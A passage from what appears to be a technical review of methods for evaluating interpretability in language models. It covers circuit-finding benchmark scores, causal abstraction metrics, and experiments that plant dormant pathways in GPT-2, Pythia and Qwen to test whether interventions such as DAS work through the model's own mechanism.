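- CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better.

If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.5, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. CPR suits a search for components that help the model give the right answer. CMD is better for studying the ordinary computation, because it penalises circuits that do the task more strongly than the model does. In a later competition on the same benchmark, one combination of methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Those circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because they excluded components that oppose it.

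Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the sentences about names, so they could check the ranking of connections directly. They scored the ranking by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the AUROC with CMD for the same task in GPT-2 small.

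| How connections were ranked | CMD in GPT-2 small (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Measured effect of patching each one | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, values from paired inputs | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, mean values | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gradients averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching each connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but ranked the true connections in the model with a known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that testing connections one at a time does not predict the effect of removing many together. The two columns come from different models, and a single known circuit is too little evidence to rank the methods. But the results show that a low CMD in one model does not guarantee that a method will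 find the true circuit in another. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly from the Pythia models and reached a compatible conclusion. Their results suggest that these methods sample from a class of equally valid circuits instead of recovering a unique one. Arad and colleagues report no scores on the known circuit for any of the methods entered in the competition.

MIB also compares methods for finding the directions that carry a variable. DAS generally did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. But the main score is interchange intervention accuracy, which DAS can raise by using a pathway that is ordinarily inactive.

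### Scores that have to reject wrong explanations

Researchers can also use known systems to test whether a score rejects wrong explanations. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems, including a compiled transformer that sorts numbers and the MOS 6502 processor. They paired each system with a valid explanation and with invalid ones. Scores based only on matching the system's outputs, or on what information its parts contain, did not reliably distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones.

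Six further experiments used small systems with subtle faults in the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six faults. Méloux and colleagues' own score, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It measures how far the system's response differs from the explanation's prediction across random interventions, including ones on parts that the explanation omits. Without the interventions on omitted parts, it missed two faults.

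This score is too strict for identifying the ordinary computation. In the toy network, the explanation "y = A" leaves out D and is correct for the inputs 2, 3 and 4. Méloux and colleagues replace the omitted parts with random noise, and noise that set D to 0.5 would raise y by 5. The explanation would then be scored as making an error, although it is correct for every undisturbed run. Something similar happened in one of their experiments, where the noise sometimes pushed the system into states it could not otherwise reach and so raised the error of the valid explanation.

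### Pathways planted in language models

Liu and Chen set out to test whether an intervention worked through the ordinary mechanism. They took four trained language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and added pathways that are silent on all of their benchmark prompts. The models' own mechanisms remain unknown, but Liu and Chen can tell exactly which interventions depend on a planted pathway by switching the pathways off and running the same intervention again.

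The experiments use two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Each intervention changes the residual stream at one layer and one token position to try to switch the model's answer to the one for a paired prompt.

A planted unit reads the input x to a later MLP and computes

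unit = ReLU(u·x − b)

where u is a direction and the threshold b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. Half of the directions are ones along which ordinary activity varies a lot, so that exaggerating an ordinary change can reach the threshold. The other half are directions in which ordinary activity hardly varies.

There are four families of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output:

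- Silent: new units write directly to the residual stream, half of them towards one of the two answers and half towards a random token.
- Hijack: the units drive one of the model's existing neurons, chosen for its large effect on the answer.
- Distributed: the units spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: the units spread it over 128 existing neurons, and a limit keeps each neuron within the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts.

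In the first three families, at least one neuron takes a value outside its ordinary range when the pathway is active, so checking neurons one at a time reveals the pathway. In the last family, only the combination of values is unusual, as when A₁ is 2 and A₂ is 4 in the network where both ordinarily equal x.

Liu and Chen call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the expected answer and the answer flips when they switch the pathways off. They also record whether the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference in favour of the answer. If the logit difference is 4 with the pathways on and 1 with them off, the pathways supply three quarters of it. The intervention is still not a wrong-mechanism success, because the answer stays the same with the pathways off.

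The tests consisted of 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. Each configuration combined a model, task, place of intervention, pathway family and random seed. Some configurations had no planted pathway, for comparison.

### Distance at the intervention against effects downstream

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes can be detected by how far the intervened activation is from natural activations. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations (local PCA). They scored each measure by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a wrong-mechanism success is further from natural activations than one of the other successes. For the three visible families, the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

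On the pronoun task, both distances scored below 0.5 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activity than genuine ones. Liu and Chen's explanation is that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Both distances did better, scoring 0.65 to 0.84, at picking out pathway-dominated interventions from all interventions, including those that failed. But a researcher interpreting an experiment usually starts from a success, and the distances were of little use among successes. Grant and colleagues' test for harmful divergence was erratic among successes, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87.

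Liu and Chen propose a test of what happens after the intervention, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC):

1. Record the range of every later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention while forcing each neuron to stay within its range, one layer at a time.
3. Measure how much of the support for the answer disappears.

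As a formula,

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD|

where LD is the logit difference after the intervention, LD_clamped is its value with the neurons held in range, and the median is taken over ordinary prompts. If the intervention gives a logit difference of 4, holding the neurons in range reduces it to 1, and a typical prompt has a difference of 2, HPC is 3/2, or 1.5.

The toy network shows why it helps to hold components within their ordinary range. Doubling A when x is 4 raises y to 38. B and D are always 0 in ordinary use, and holding them at 0 lowers y to 8, so 30 of the 38 came from activity that never ordinarily occurs. Setting A to 5 gives y = 5 whether or not B and D are held at 0, which correctly identifies that intervention as harmless.

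On the visible families, HPC had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model and on both tasks. A simpler measure of how unusual the later activity was, without clamping, scored 0.57 to 0.94. Later activity can be unusual without affecting the answer, and clamping tests whether it has an effect. Liu and Chen acknowledge that these high scores are partly due to the test's design. For the silent family, holding the planted units at their ordinary value of zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how they define the right answer.

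HPC mostly failed on the in-range family, which is the harder test because no single neuron leaves its range. Liu and Chen also tried a version of HPC that first moves each layer's activity to a surface fitted to nearby natural activations, which can correct unusual combinations of activations. The table gives the AUROC for both versions on in-range pathways.

| Model | Pronouns: ranges only | Pronouns: with surface | Verbs: ranges only | Verbs: with surface |
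|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The second version does better in the larger models, but for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B no method that Liu and Chen tested was reliably better than chance. A researcher also could not know in advance whether a given model and task would resemble that case or an easier one.

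These figures are averages over several configurations, and results from single configurations are noisy. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### How often DAS used the planted pathways

Makelov and colleagues argued that a search for an effective direction can settle on a dormant pathway. Liu and Chen counted how often this happens by training DAS on models with planted pathways. The table shows the percentage of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated. Where an entry is a range, it covers the three visible families.

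| Model | Pronouns, visible | Verbs, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Verbs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 | 17 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 | 16 | 18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 | 25 | 38 |

In GPT-2 small, DAS switched the pronoun in about 90% of cases, but nearly all of those successes depended mostly on pathways that the model never uses on the benchmark prompts. Such a high success rate would normally count as strong evidence that the model stores gender along the direction DAS found. For verbs, where the model's own signal is strong, a smaller share of successes depended mostly on unused pathways, but that share rose with model size. DAS used in-range pathways much less than visible ones for pronouns in every model, while for verbs the difference was clear only in the two largest models.

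These percentages do not estimate how often DAS goes wrong in practice, because Liu and Chen made the planted pathways strong. Exceeding a threshold by one standard deviation of ordinary variation moves the logit difference by about 3. A pathway that arose by accident during training might be much weaker.

DAS also activated the pathways when Liu and Chen trained it on the unmodified models, added the pathways afterwards, and applied the learned change at 0.2 to 4 times its original strength. On the pronoun task, visible pathways dominated 31% to 77% of the successes, depending on the model and family. This supports the earlier concern about amplified activity.

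Another experiment prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal, which were the 32 directions of greatest variation at the intervention site (its principal components) and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. With visible pathways present, this restricted DAS still switched the pronoun in 8% to 26% of cases on average, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

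### A penalty on unusual later activity

Liu and Chen then changed the training objective of DAS in GPT-2 small by adding a penalty for later MLP activity that departs from what is natural for the intended answer. This penalty applies to the layers that respond to the intervention, whereas Grant and colleagues' loss compares activations at the point of intervention, where a misleading direction can look perfect.

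On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from 98.5–100% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could therefore find a direction that works through the model's own computation, but without the penalty, nothing in its training favored one.

The penalty did not fix the restricted version of DAS. With hijack pathways, for example, it lowered the success rate from 66% to 17%, but planted pathways still dominated every remaining success. Liu and Chen conclude that researchers should not trust successes from a search that excludes the real signal, even with the penalty. They have tested the penalty only in GPT-2 small.

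### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen counted how many successful interventions in unaltered models had an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more support than a typical prompt's whole logit difference. For the standard interventions (copying a whole activation, adding a difference of means, and DAS), at most 0.8% of successful interventions did so in any model or task, including the sentences about Mary and John, which were tested in three of the models.

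Results for restricted DAS were more mixed. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases on average when Liu and Chen excluded only the direction DAS had found and one principal component. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen take this as consistent with Wu and colleagues' view that such successes can come from a real signal that spans more than a few directions.

In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the verb task exceeded the threshold: 49 of 154 when the search excluded one component, and 47 of 155 when it excluded four. On the pronoun task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the final token, and they involved ordinarily active neurons that had moved outside their range, not dormant ones. The interventions also moved the residual stream 2.5 to 7 times further from natural activity than copying a whole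 activation at the same place did.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without a planted pathway they cannot confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism. Later layers may also respond to the clamping itself, as they do in self-repair, and this would distort the measurement. Candidates are also rare. The restricted search succeeded only 6% of the time on the verb task, so about 2% of attempts were candidates.

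The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways. The threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. If unmodified models often reached the expected answer through unusual combinations of ordinary values, the threshold would miss nearly all of those cases.

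The check is also limited to MLP neurons at the final token. It excludes attention heads and other positions, and in the two largest models it covers only every second layer. Liu and Chen measured the ordinary ranges on the same templated prompts they used for the interventions, so the results apply only to those prompts.
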